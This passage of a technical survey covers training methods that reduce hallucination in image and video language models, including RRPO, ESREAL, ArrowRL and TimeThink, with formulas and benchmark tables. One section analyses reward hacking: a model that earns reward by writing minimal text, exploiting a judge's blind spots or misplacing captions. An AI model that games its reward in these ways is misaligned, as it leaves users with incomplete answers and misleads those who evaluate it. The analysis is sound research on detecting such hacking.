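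Accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, α. The 3B model scored 81.7% on V* with α at 0.03, 83.3% at 0.1 and 78.5% at 0.3, and the last score is lower than with no penalty. Min and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty also punishes harmless words within the flagged strings, such as articles and prepositions. Variation between training runs could also explain part of the pattern. The researchers chose α using benchmarks that appear in the main results, which may slightly inflate the gains.

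Perceval can also correct responses without further training of the model. It finds the first false claim, a program cuts the response just before it, and the model continues from there. With up to 16 rounds, this raised the 3B model's accuracy on V* to 89.5%, compared with 85.9% from sampling 16 responses and taking the most common answer. The two methods don't require the same resources, since only the first needs a separately trained judge.

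All these tests score final answers, so they don't measure how often the model makes false claims on the way to a correct one.

### Errors in the labels

Segment rewards assign credit correctly only if the labels are correct. In *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues describe a related method in which GPT-4V finds and corrects errors sentence by sentence. A manual check put its accuracy at 93.5%.

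Even a labeller this accurate can raise many false alarms, and its flags become less reliable as the model improves. Suppose it correctly labels 93.5% of true sentences and 93.5% of false ones, and that 100 of 1,000 sentences are false. It flags about 94 of the false sentences and 59 of the true ones, so 38% of its flags are wrong. If training reduces the false sentences to 20 in 1,000, it flags about 19 of them and 64 true ones, so 77% of its flags are wrong.

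A checker's random mistakes partly cancel out over many samples, but training reinforces its systematic ones. This is a particular risk for FGAIF because its checker, LLaVA-1.5, is closely related to the model being trained and may share its biases. SENTINEL reduces the risk by requiring two detection programs to agree, which worked better than using either alone. But both programs can still miss the same small object, and training doesn't use the objects they disagree on, which are probably the difficult ones.

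Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, obtain labels without a language model as judge. Their method, ESREAL, gives a caption to an image generator and compares the resulting picture with the original. A detection program looks for each object from the caption in both pictures, and the words get three kinds of penalty:

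- An object that appears in the generated picture but not in the original costs its word 1 point.
- If the object appears in both, the penalty grows as the two image regions become less similar, which is meant to catch wrong attributes.
- A positional word such as "left" costs up to 1 point, depending on how much the direction from one object to the other differs between the pictures.

The generator makes four pictures per caption to reduce the effect of chance. Even so, a correct word can get a penalty. If the caption mentions a dog but not its colour, the generator may draw a black one, and the word "dog" is then penalised because the real dog is brown. Kim, Kim and colleagues tested the penalties on pairs of captions, one correct and one with errors added by GPT-4. The caption with errors got the larger penalty in 78% of pairs.

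Labels can also lose their location when they are averaged into the training objective. Xu, Zhu and colleagues grade the severity of each false sentence by how many types of error it contains and whether the model identifies the error when asked. They then average the grades into one weight for the whole response. If a response has two equally long sentences, one with a mild error graded 0.5 and one with a severe error graded 2.25, both get a weight of 1.375 in the DPO loss.

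### Silence as reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward is supposed to measure. When a reward only penalizes false claims, the simplest way to hack it is to make no claims.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that there is a book in the photograph. If it loses 1 point for each false object and gains nothing for a true one, it loses 0.1 points on average by mentioning the book and none by leaving it out. The best response is therefore an empty one, however well the model perceives the image. If the model instead gains 1 point for a true object and loses λ for a false one, mentioning an object raises its expected score when the probability that the object is there exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and 75% when λ is 3.

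ESREAL shows that this happens in practice. Its full reward combines the penalties with a KL penalty and a score for how similar the whole generated picture is to the original. A caption that leaves out most of the scene produces a very different picture and scores badly. When Kim, Kim and colleagues removed this whole-response score, InstructBLIP produced minimal text, which avoided penalties. Its CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human captions, fell from 7.85 to 3.83, below the 5.99 it had before training.

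GPT-4V counted the errors per caption on 200 images:

| Training of InstructBLIP | All errors | Object errors | Attribute errors | Relation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42 | 1.23 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| ESREAL | 1.49 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| without the whole-response score | 2.12 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 1.40 |
| with only the whole-response score | 2.26 | 1.15 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

The model that wrote minimal text had the fewest object and attribute errors, so it would rank above the full method if only invented objects were counted. In the last row, the whole-response score does little to reduce hallucination by itself, so ESREAL needs both parts.

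The full method may still make models' descriptions slightly less complete. In Kim, Kim and colleagues' figures, coverage fell from 45% to 42% for LLaVA and from 36% to 34% for InstructBLIP, and stayed at 44% for mPLUG-Owl2, although they write that it improved. These losses are small compared with the drop in LLaVA's CHAIR_s, from 64% to 43%.

Rewards based on a reference discourage omissions better, because leaving something out makes a response less similar to the reference. But models can exploit them in other ways. In their experiment with scientific figures, Kim and colleagues worried that a model asked to reason first might put its captions in the wrong place and still earn full segment rewards. They therefore gave a reward of −1 to any response with missing, repeated or misordered panel labels.

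Hacking is harder to detect when it exploits a judge's mistakes. During training, Min and colleagues tracked the share of responses in which Perceval found a false claim. The share fell at first and then levelled off. They take this as evidence against serious hacking, since a model learning to deceive the judge should have kept pushing the share down. But the share is based on Perceval's own judgments, so it leaves out every false claim that Perceval misses. It would also fall if the model made fewer claims about the image. A better test would have people label responses from the beginning and end of training, and count the true claims as well as the false ones.

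## Preference training for video with local rewards and a KL penalty

Sarkar and Etemad presented Refined Regularized Preference Optimization (RRPO) at NeurIPS in 2025. It trains models that take video as input, combining rewards for single phrases with a token-wise KL penalty. RRPO builds on DPA, the phrase-level method for still images, but collects the false phrases from the model itself and scores them differently.

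### Pairs from the model's own errors

The questions come from VideoChat-IT, a public collection of video instructions with accepted answers. Sarkar and Etemad mask 25% to 50% of every frame in each video and shuffle the frames, then have the model answer a question about the damaged copy. With so little evidence, the model has to rely on patterns learned in training, so its mistakes should resemble those it makes when it underuses the evidence in an intact video.

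A program checks the multiple-choice and yes-or-no answers. For open questions, GPT-4o-mini compares the model's answer with the accepted one. The researchers keep only the wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini then lists the key differences between each wrong answer and the accepted one, such as a different object or action. If the answers are long, it also inserts the model's errors into a copy of the accepted answer, so that the two versions differ only in the relevant phrases. Each wrong phrase gets the same number as its correct counterpart, and the training program uses these numbers to find the tokens to compare.

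This produced about 25,000 pairs for VideoChat2, 22,000 for LongVU and 21,000 for LLaVA-Video. During training, both responses go with the undamaged video.

The type of damage makes a large difference. The table shows results for VideoChat2 on TVBench, which tests temporal understanding, and VideoHallucer, which tests hallucination. The last column shows the average change across these two tests and two general ones.

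| Video used to collect errors | TVBench (%) | VideoHallucer (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.0 | 23.1 | – |
| Undamaged | 40.7 | 16.0 | −3.5 |
| Shuffled | 43.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| Masked | 44.0 | 26.2 | +2.0 |
| Masked and shuffled | 45.8 | 32.9 | +4.1 |

Training the model on its errors from undamaged videos made it worse, which is surprising because these are the mistakes it actually makes. Sarkar and Etemad suspect that such pairs generalise poorly. Another possible reason is that VideoChat2 had already trained on much of this material, so many of the questions it still got wrong may have faulty accepted answers.

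Shuffling alone did not help either, even on TVBench. A model that ignores frame order gives much the same answer whether or not the frames are shuffled, so shuffling may produce few new errors to learn from. For LongVU and LLaVA-Video, masking combined with shuffling within short stretches of video worked best. The researchers compared the types of damage on benchmarks that also appear in their main results, which may slightly inflate the gains.

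### The loss for "before" and "after"

RRPO scores each phrase the way DPO scores a whole response:

phrase score = β × log [ probability of the phrase under the new model / probability under the reference model ]

It then adds up the differences over all pairs of phrases:

margin = sum over all pairs of ( score of the correct phrase − score of the wrong phrase )

This margin replaces the difference between whole responses in the DPO loss, and a token-wise KL penalty joins it:

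loss = −log σ( margin ) + α × KL penalty

The penalty is a forward KL, summed over every token of the correct response. Sarkar and Etemad include it because a model could otherwise increase the margin with short, incomplete responses that contain the right key words. The paper's formula gives the penalty the wrong sign, which would reward drift, but the pseudo-code in the appendix adds it correctly.

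Take the kitchen clip, in which a woman cracks two eggs and then stirs. The correct response is "She cracks the eggs before she stirs", and the wrong one has "after" in place of "before". Suppose the reference model gives "before" a probability of 0.4, "after" 0.5 and all other words together 0.1. Training changes the first two to 0.6 and 0.3. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.01, the values used for LLaVA-Video, the calculation is:

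- score of "before": 0.1 × log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.041
- score of "after": 0.1 × log(0.3/0.5) ≈ −0.051
- margin: 0.041 + 0.051 ≈ 0.092
- first part of the loss: −log σ(0.092) ≈ 0.648, down from 0.693 before training
- KL at this word: 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.093 nats, which adds only 0.001 to the loss

The penalty therefore does little to prevent the correction itself. But if the other words of the correct response had drifted by 5 nats in total, the penalty would add 0.05, more than the 0.045 gained from the margin.

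For this pair, the changed word would affect the margin in both methods, but "she stirs" would affect only DPO's. Those words follow "before" in one response and "after" in the other, so their scores can differ, and RRPO leaves them out of its margin. "She cracks the eggs" follows the same text in both responses, so its scores are equal and cancel out in DPO. The difference between the methods grows when a response is long and the first change comes early.

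Dividing by the reference model's probability also addresses a weakness of DPA, which compares the raw probabilities of two phrases even when they follow different text. The reference model evaluates each phrase in the same context as the model being trained, so the ratio reflects what training has changed.

Adding the margins before applying σ lets a large margin on one error weaken the push to correct another. Suppose a response has the wrong coat colour and the wrong order of events, and training has raised the colour's margin to 3 while the order's margin has fallen to −0.5. The total is 2.5, so the loss is only 0.08, and the push to correct the order is about an eighth of what it would be if the order had its own loss.

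The loss also does not require the model to use the video. The model can learn to prefer "before" because people usually crack eggs before they stir, just as the image model in the mDPO experiment improved without images. Adding a matching pair with the video reversed, so that "after" is correct, would remove this shortcut, but RRPO's data does not deliberately include such pairs.

### The bound on the gradient

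Sarkar and Etemad also argue mathematically that RRPO is more stable than DPO. They assume that the gradient of any single token's log-probability has a length of at most M. The gradient of each ranking loss then satisfies:

RRPO: length of the gradient ≤ β × M × number of tokens in the differing phrases

DPO: length of the gradient ≤ β × M × number of tokens in both responses

If each word in the example is one token, the gradient's upper bound is 2βM for RRPO and 14βM for DPO, so RRPO's bound is lower when β is the same. This does not prove the paper's conclusion that RRPO's gradient itself is much smaller, because DPO's gradient may be far below its bound. In the example, the contributions of the first four words cancel out, which already lowers DPO's bound from 14βM to 6βM. The comparison also depends on β, which the researchers set to 0.9 for VideoChat2, 0.5 for LongVU and 0.1 for LLaVA-Video.

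The paper then argues, less convincingly, that the gradient of the KL term is always negative and therefore shortens the total gradient. A gradient is a vector, so it cannot be negative as a whole. At the start of training, when the trained and reference models are identical, the KL gradient is exactly zero. Later it usually pulls the trained model back towards the reference model, which may shorten or lengthen the total gradient.

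A small gradient also does not always produce a small update. The researchers trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so scaling down all the gradients barely changes the updates. The measured drift is better evidence of stability than the bound.

### Results on three video models

The three base models have about 7 billion parameters each and differ in their encoders and language models. Training changed only small add-on matrices in the language model, used 16 frames per video by default, and took between 1 and 10 hours on four GPUs. MVBench is a general test with short videos, Video-MME covers many lengths, and LongVideoBench focuses on long videos. All figures in the table are percentages.

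| Model | VideoHallucer | VidHalluc | TVBench | TempCompass | MVBench | Video-MME | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2 | 23.1 | 73.3 | 44.0 | 59.3 | 60.2 | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| with DPO | 22.1 | 72.4 | 45.7 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 43.0 | 41.0 |
| with RRPO | 32.9 | 76.4 | 45.8 | 60.2 | 59.0 | 44.3 | 42.8 |
| LLaVA-Video | 50.0 | 76.6 | 51.0 | 66.0 | 61.1 | 64.0 | 60.1 |
| with DPO | 53.3 | 76.5 | 51.9 | 66.4 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 59.4 |
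| with RRPO | 55.7 | 76.5 | 51.9 | 66.8 | 62.2 | 64.5 | 60.4 |
| LongVU | 39.2 | 67.3 | 53.7 | 63.9 | 65.5 | 56.2 | 48.6 |
| with DPO | 40.9 | 68.5 | 54.3 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| with RRPO | 44.0 | 71.7 | 56.5 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 57.7 | 49.7 |

On VideoHallucer, RRPO reduces hallucination in all three models by 4.8 to 9.8 points. DPO lowers LLaVA-Video's scores on all three general tests, but RRPO avoids these losses. The only clear loss with RRPO is VideoChat2's drop on MVBench.

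The gains on the temporal tests TVBench and TempCompass are much smaller, ranging from 0.6 to 2.8 points, and DPO does almost as well for VideoChat2 and LLaVA-Video. Training LLaVA-Video with 32 frames instead of 16 raised its score by another 0.3 points on TVBench and 0.6 on TempCompass.

VideoHallucer has a separate temporal category, where the score rose from 8.0% to 24.0% for VideoChat2, from 56.5% to 65.5% for LLaVA-Video and from 46.0% to 48.0% for LongVU. All category scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 items per category. LongVU's gain would then be four items.

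The VidHalluc figures provide little evidence about whether RRPO corrects mistakes about "before" and "after". They average the two kinds of question about actions and the questions about scene changes, but leave out the benchmark's questions about which of two actions came first. Those questions would have tested this most directly.

### Separating the local rewards from the penalty

For LongVU, Sarkar and Etemad also trained one version without the local rewards and one without the KL penalty. Together with the full method and DPO, which has neither, these versions cover all four combinations. MLVU is another test with long videos.

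| Training | VideoHallucer (%) | TVBench (%) | MLVU (%) | Video-MME (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 53.7 | 63.6 | 56.2 | – |
| DPO | 40.9 | 54.3 | 63.6 | 56.6 | +0.7 |
| Local rewards only | 39.1 | 54.9 | 63.9 | 57.4 | +0.6 |
| KL penalty only | 43.0 | 54.3 | 64.5 | 57.8 | +1.7 |
| Both (RRPO) | 44.0 | 56.5 | 64.5 | 57.7 | +2.5 |

The KL penalty accounts for most of the improvement. On average, it adds about one point without local rewards and almost two with them. Local rewards add nothing on average without the penalty and 0.8 points with it.

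On VideoHallucer, the penalty alone gives most of the gain, and local rewards alone leave the model at its starting score. On TVBench, the penalty alone is no better than DPO, but the combination is 2.2 points better. This fits the idea that precise rewards help with temporal detail once something keeps the rest of the model stable. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model, with a single figure for each setting.

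RRPO drifted much less from the original model than DPO did, with a KL divergence of about 1 compared with about 20, even though RRPO used a higher learning rate. DPA and TDPO, the method with a KL term for each token, drifted about as little as RRPO but gained only 0.7 and 0.8 points on average, so low drift alone does not produce better answers.

RRPO computes its KL penalty on the correct responses from the training pairs. The same choice made DPA less effective at reducing invented objects in captions. RRPO may avoid this problem because its penalty weight, α, is only 0.01 to 0.05, while DPA's was 0.4 for a model of similar size. The comparison is rough because the two losses are on different scales. Sarkar and Etemad did not test computing the penalty on other texts.

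### Pairs from relevant and missing segments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models*, also damage the input to obtain worse responses, but they remove frames instead of masking and shuffling them. Their method works in four steps:

1. An image model captions the frames of a selected segment, and GPT-4o-mini writes questions based on the captions.
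2. The video model answers each question using the frames of that segment. This becomes the better response.
3. The model answers again using either frames from elsewhere in the video or only some of the relevant ones. This becomes the worse response.
4. GPT-4o-mini compares both responses with the captions and discards pairs in which the better response is wrong, the worse one is actually better, or the question is ambiguous.

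Training uses ordinary DPO on whole responses plus a term that makes the better response more likely. There is no token-wise KL penalty.

With 10,000 pairs, LongVA-7B improved from 51.3% to 54.2% on LongVideoBench, from 58.8% to 61.7% on MLVU and from 52.6% to 55.1% on Video-MME. Training on the better responses alone gave 52.7%, 58.9% and 53.9%, so contrasting them with worse responses helped. An equal mix of irrelevant and incomplete segments worked best. Filtering also helped, as the three scores without it were 52.5%, 60.1% and 53.6%.

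These pairs teach a model to find the relevant part of a long video. They don't systematically contrast two orders of the same events, so there is little reason to expect better answers about order. Sarkar and Etemad's results for the published LLaVA-Video version of this model are consistent with this. It scored 51.1% on TVBench and 50.6% on VideoHallucer, almost the same as the untrained model's 51.0% and 50.0%. RRPO reached 52.2% and 55.8% with about twice as many pairs. On Video-MME without subtitles, the two were nearly equal, at 65.6% and 65.5%.

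The method could also discourage justified caution. If the model correctly answers that the remaining frames do not show something, training treats that answer as the worse response, which is right when the training input includes the missing segment. But a model that learns to avoid such answers in general will guess when sparse sampling has skipped the evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues did not test this.

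### ArrowRL: different answers for reversed videos

*Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* targets order directly with a method called ArrowRL. It uses GRPO, and each rollout for the ordinary video gets

reward = similarity to the target answer + α × ( 1 − similarity to the model's answer for the reversed video ).

For open answers and captions, the language model Llama-3.1-70B rates each similarity from 0 to 1, and α is 0.5. The second term matters most when the target answer is vague. Suppose a clip shows a door opening, the target is "A person moves a door", and the model describes the reversed clip as "A person closes a door". One rollout says "opens" and another says "closes". If both score 0.5 for similarity to the target, the first term is the same for both. If "opens" scores 0.3 for similarity to the reversed-clip answer and "closes" scores 1.0, their rewards are 0.5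 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.85 and 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 1.0) = 0.5, so training favours "opens".

Many questions, such as the colour of a door, have the same answer whether the video plays forward or backward. ArrowRL therefore drops the second term if the answer for the reversed video has a similarity above 0.5 to the target. It also drops the term when the target is "opens" and the model, ignoring direction, describes the door as opening in both videos. The captioning data includes human captions for both directions, so training on the reversed clip can still correct this error.

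The second term also reduces the penalty for invented details. A false detail that lowers both similarities by 0.2 lowers the first term by 0.2 but raises the second by 0.1.

The training set has about 24,600 examples, and training takes about three days on six GPUs. The table shows results before and after training. The Vinoground group score requires a model to match contrasting videos and captions in both directions, and guessing scores 16.7%.

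| Test | LLaVA-OneVision-7B (%) | Qwen2-VL-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVBench | 48.9 → 49.9 | 48.6 → 51.5 | 54.7 → 56.2 |
| TempCompass | 69.6 → 70.7 | 72.3 → 74.8 | 73.8 → 75.5 |
| Vinoground, group score | 14.8 → 17.6 | 14.4 → 20.0 | 16.4 → 27.2 |
| Choosing the caption for the right direction | 62.4 → 66.1 | 62.3 → 68.8 | 66.6 → 69.6 |
| Recognising which clip runs backwards | 51.6 → 57.4 | 51.6 → 72.6 | 51.6 → 54.8 |

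Before training, all three models gave the same answer to every question in the last row. ArrowRL's reward for reversed videos does not apply to that task, so the gains there come from ordinary training on similar questions.

An ablation with Qwen2.5-VL provides better evidence for the reward. Average accuracy on the benchmark introduced with ArrowRL was 56.2% before training, 55.6% after training without the second term and 60.7% with it. Applying the term to every question, including those where direction doesn't matter, gave 58.3%, and supervised training on the same data gave 57.4%. The contrast between directions therefore improves accuracy in a way that more examples alone do not.

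However, the gains on TVBench are about as small as RRPO's. The benchmarks contain mostly multiple-choice questions and do not measure how often the trained models reverse events in a long description. The researchers also limited the study to short videos.

### Rewards for time-stamped segments

Several methods from 2026 reward a model for identifying when the evidence appears in the video. If a response places the eggs at 4 to 8 seconds and the stirring at 9 to 14, the timestamps show the order, and each claim can be checked separately.

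Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TimeThink*, train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason in steps that each cite an interval of the video. The reward for a step is the overlap between its interval and the best-matching evidence segment:

overlap = time that both intervals share / time that at least one of them covers

If the evidence runs from 10 to 20 seconds, citing 12 to 18 scores 6/10, or 0.6, while citing the whole first minute scores only 10/60, or 0.17, because the interval is much longer than the evidence. Training compares each step's reward with the rewards of all other steps in the group of rollouts. It multiplies the resulting advantage by 0.5 and adds it to the advantage of the whole response, but only for the reasoning tokens. Training also keeps GRPO's KL penalty.

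A program cuts the training videos into shots, and Qwen3-VL-235B rates each shot from 0 to 10 for its relevance to a question and its answer. Shots that score above a threshold serve as evidence, which gives about 20,000 examples without human labels.

With training otherwise identical, the step rewards raised the average overlap on Charades-STA, a test of finding described moments, from 49.3% to 54.3%. Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.4% on Video-MME and from 64.2% to 66.7% on MLVU. On Charades-STA, rewarding only overlaps above a threshold gave 51.1%, and averaging the overlap over all evidence segments gave 52.9%. Li, Guo and colleagues explain that averaging over all segments penalises a step for not covering events it was never meant to describe.

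The benefits beyond finding moments are limited. The full model scored 65.5% on Video-MME and 60.8% on LongVideoBench, while Qwen2.5-VL scored slightly higher without this training, at 66.1% and 61.3%. On CG-Bench, which has long videos, average overlap rose only from 4.9% with ordinary GRPO to 5.6% with the full model.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether a step describes its interval correctly. A step with the right timestamps receives the full reward even if it wrongly describes the woman as stirring before she cracks the eggs. And since only the best match counts, the model can cite the same obvious segment in several steps and leave another segment unexamined.

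Other methods check the content or the order more closely. *SER* (2026) requires each claim to name an object, mark it with a box and give a time. A second vision-language model then judges the marked region in the nearest sampled frame, and the reward is smaller the further the claimed time is from that frame. This ties each claim to a frame the model received, but the method averages the scores into one reward for the whole response, so false claims receive the same reward as true ones.

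*Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* (2026) rewards reasoning that becomes less likely when the frames around the start and end of an event are shuffled. The reward applies only if the predicted interval overlaps enough with the correct one. This tests order more directly than overlap alone, but reasoning that depends on the frames' order may still describe that order incorrectly.

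*Long-to-Short Video Evidence Reasoning for Grounded Question Answering* (2026) favours measuring overlap as the shared time divided by the length of the predicted interval. If the evidence runs from 10 to 20 seconds, a prediction of 12 to 14 seconds then scores 1, compared with 0.2 under the usual formula. This suits questions that a brief glimpse can answer, but works poorly for claims about duration, which depend on when an event starts and ends.

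Some rewards check the form of the reasoning or its consistency. *Towards Temporal Compositional Reasoning in Long-Form Sports Videos* (2026) rewards the share of reasoning steps that contain any time, and separately rewards correct times. In *Video Evidence to Reasoning Efficient Video Understanding via Explicit Evidence Grounding* (2026), one part of the reward compares the times cited in the reasoning with the evidence the model predicted. A model could earn this part by making the same error in both, so the method also compares the prediction with the correct evidence. *Multi-Agent Self-Improving Reinforcement Learning for Video Reasoning* (2026) instead uses a frozen verifier to score the proposed segments, which keeps the standard fixed during training but makes it depend on the verifier's perception.

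### Orders that the frames never showed

None of these rewards can recover the order of events when it is missing from the input. Suppose 100 recordings all produce the same sampled frames, which show a closed notebook and a dark lamp, then an open notebook and a lit lamp. In 60 of the recordings the notebook opened first, and in 40 the lamp came on first. The model receives the same input each time, so the probabilities it assigns to "before" and "after" can't change from one recording to another.

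Preference training on such recordings teaches the model which order is more common, but it can also make the model far too confident. Suppose "before" and "after" are the only possible words and start at 50% each. With RRPO's settings for LLaVA-Video, the loss over these 100 pairs is lowest when "before" has a probability of about 91%. Without the KL penalty, it would be about 98%. One pass over the training data may not get that far, but it pushes the model toward treating a 60% tendency as nearly certain, which the frames do not support.

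RRPO's data may contain such pairs. The accepted answers describe whole videos, but the model trains on 16 frames, and GPT-4o-mini compares only the texts. Sarkar and Etemad do not check whether the frames show what the correct phrase describes. The problem should be rare in clips of a few seconds and more common in longer recordings with brief events.

In one published failure of ArrowRL, a question asks who is about to get married. The decisive clue is a man holding a ring, but none of the 16 sampled frames captured it. Both before and after training, the model answered that it was unclear. That answer was faithful to the frames and right given what they showed, but the benchmark counts it as an error. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* suggests better frame selection or the use of sound as remedies.

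Word-level training could teach such answers if the pairs included them. For frames that leave the order open, the better response would be "The frames do not show which came first", and the worse one would give either order. For the same recording with the decisive frames restored, the better response would give the true order, so the model could not succeed by always declining to answer. EvOrderBench already uses matched selections like these for testing. Running it on a model before and after RRPO would show whether the training makes claims about order more accurate or only more confident.
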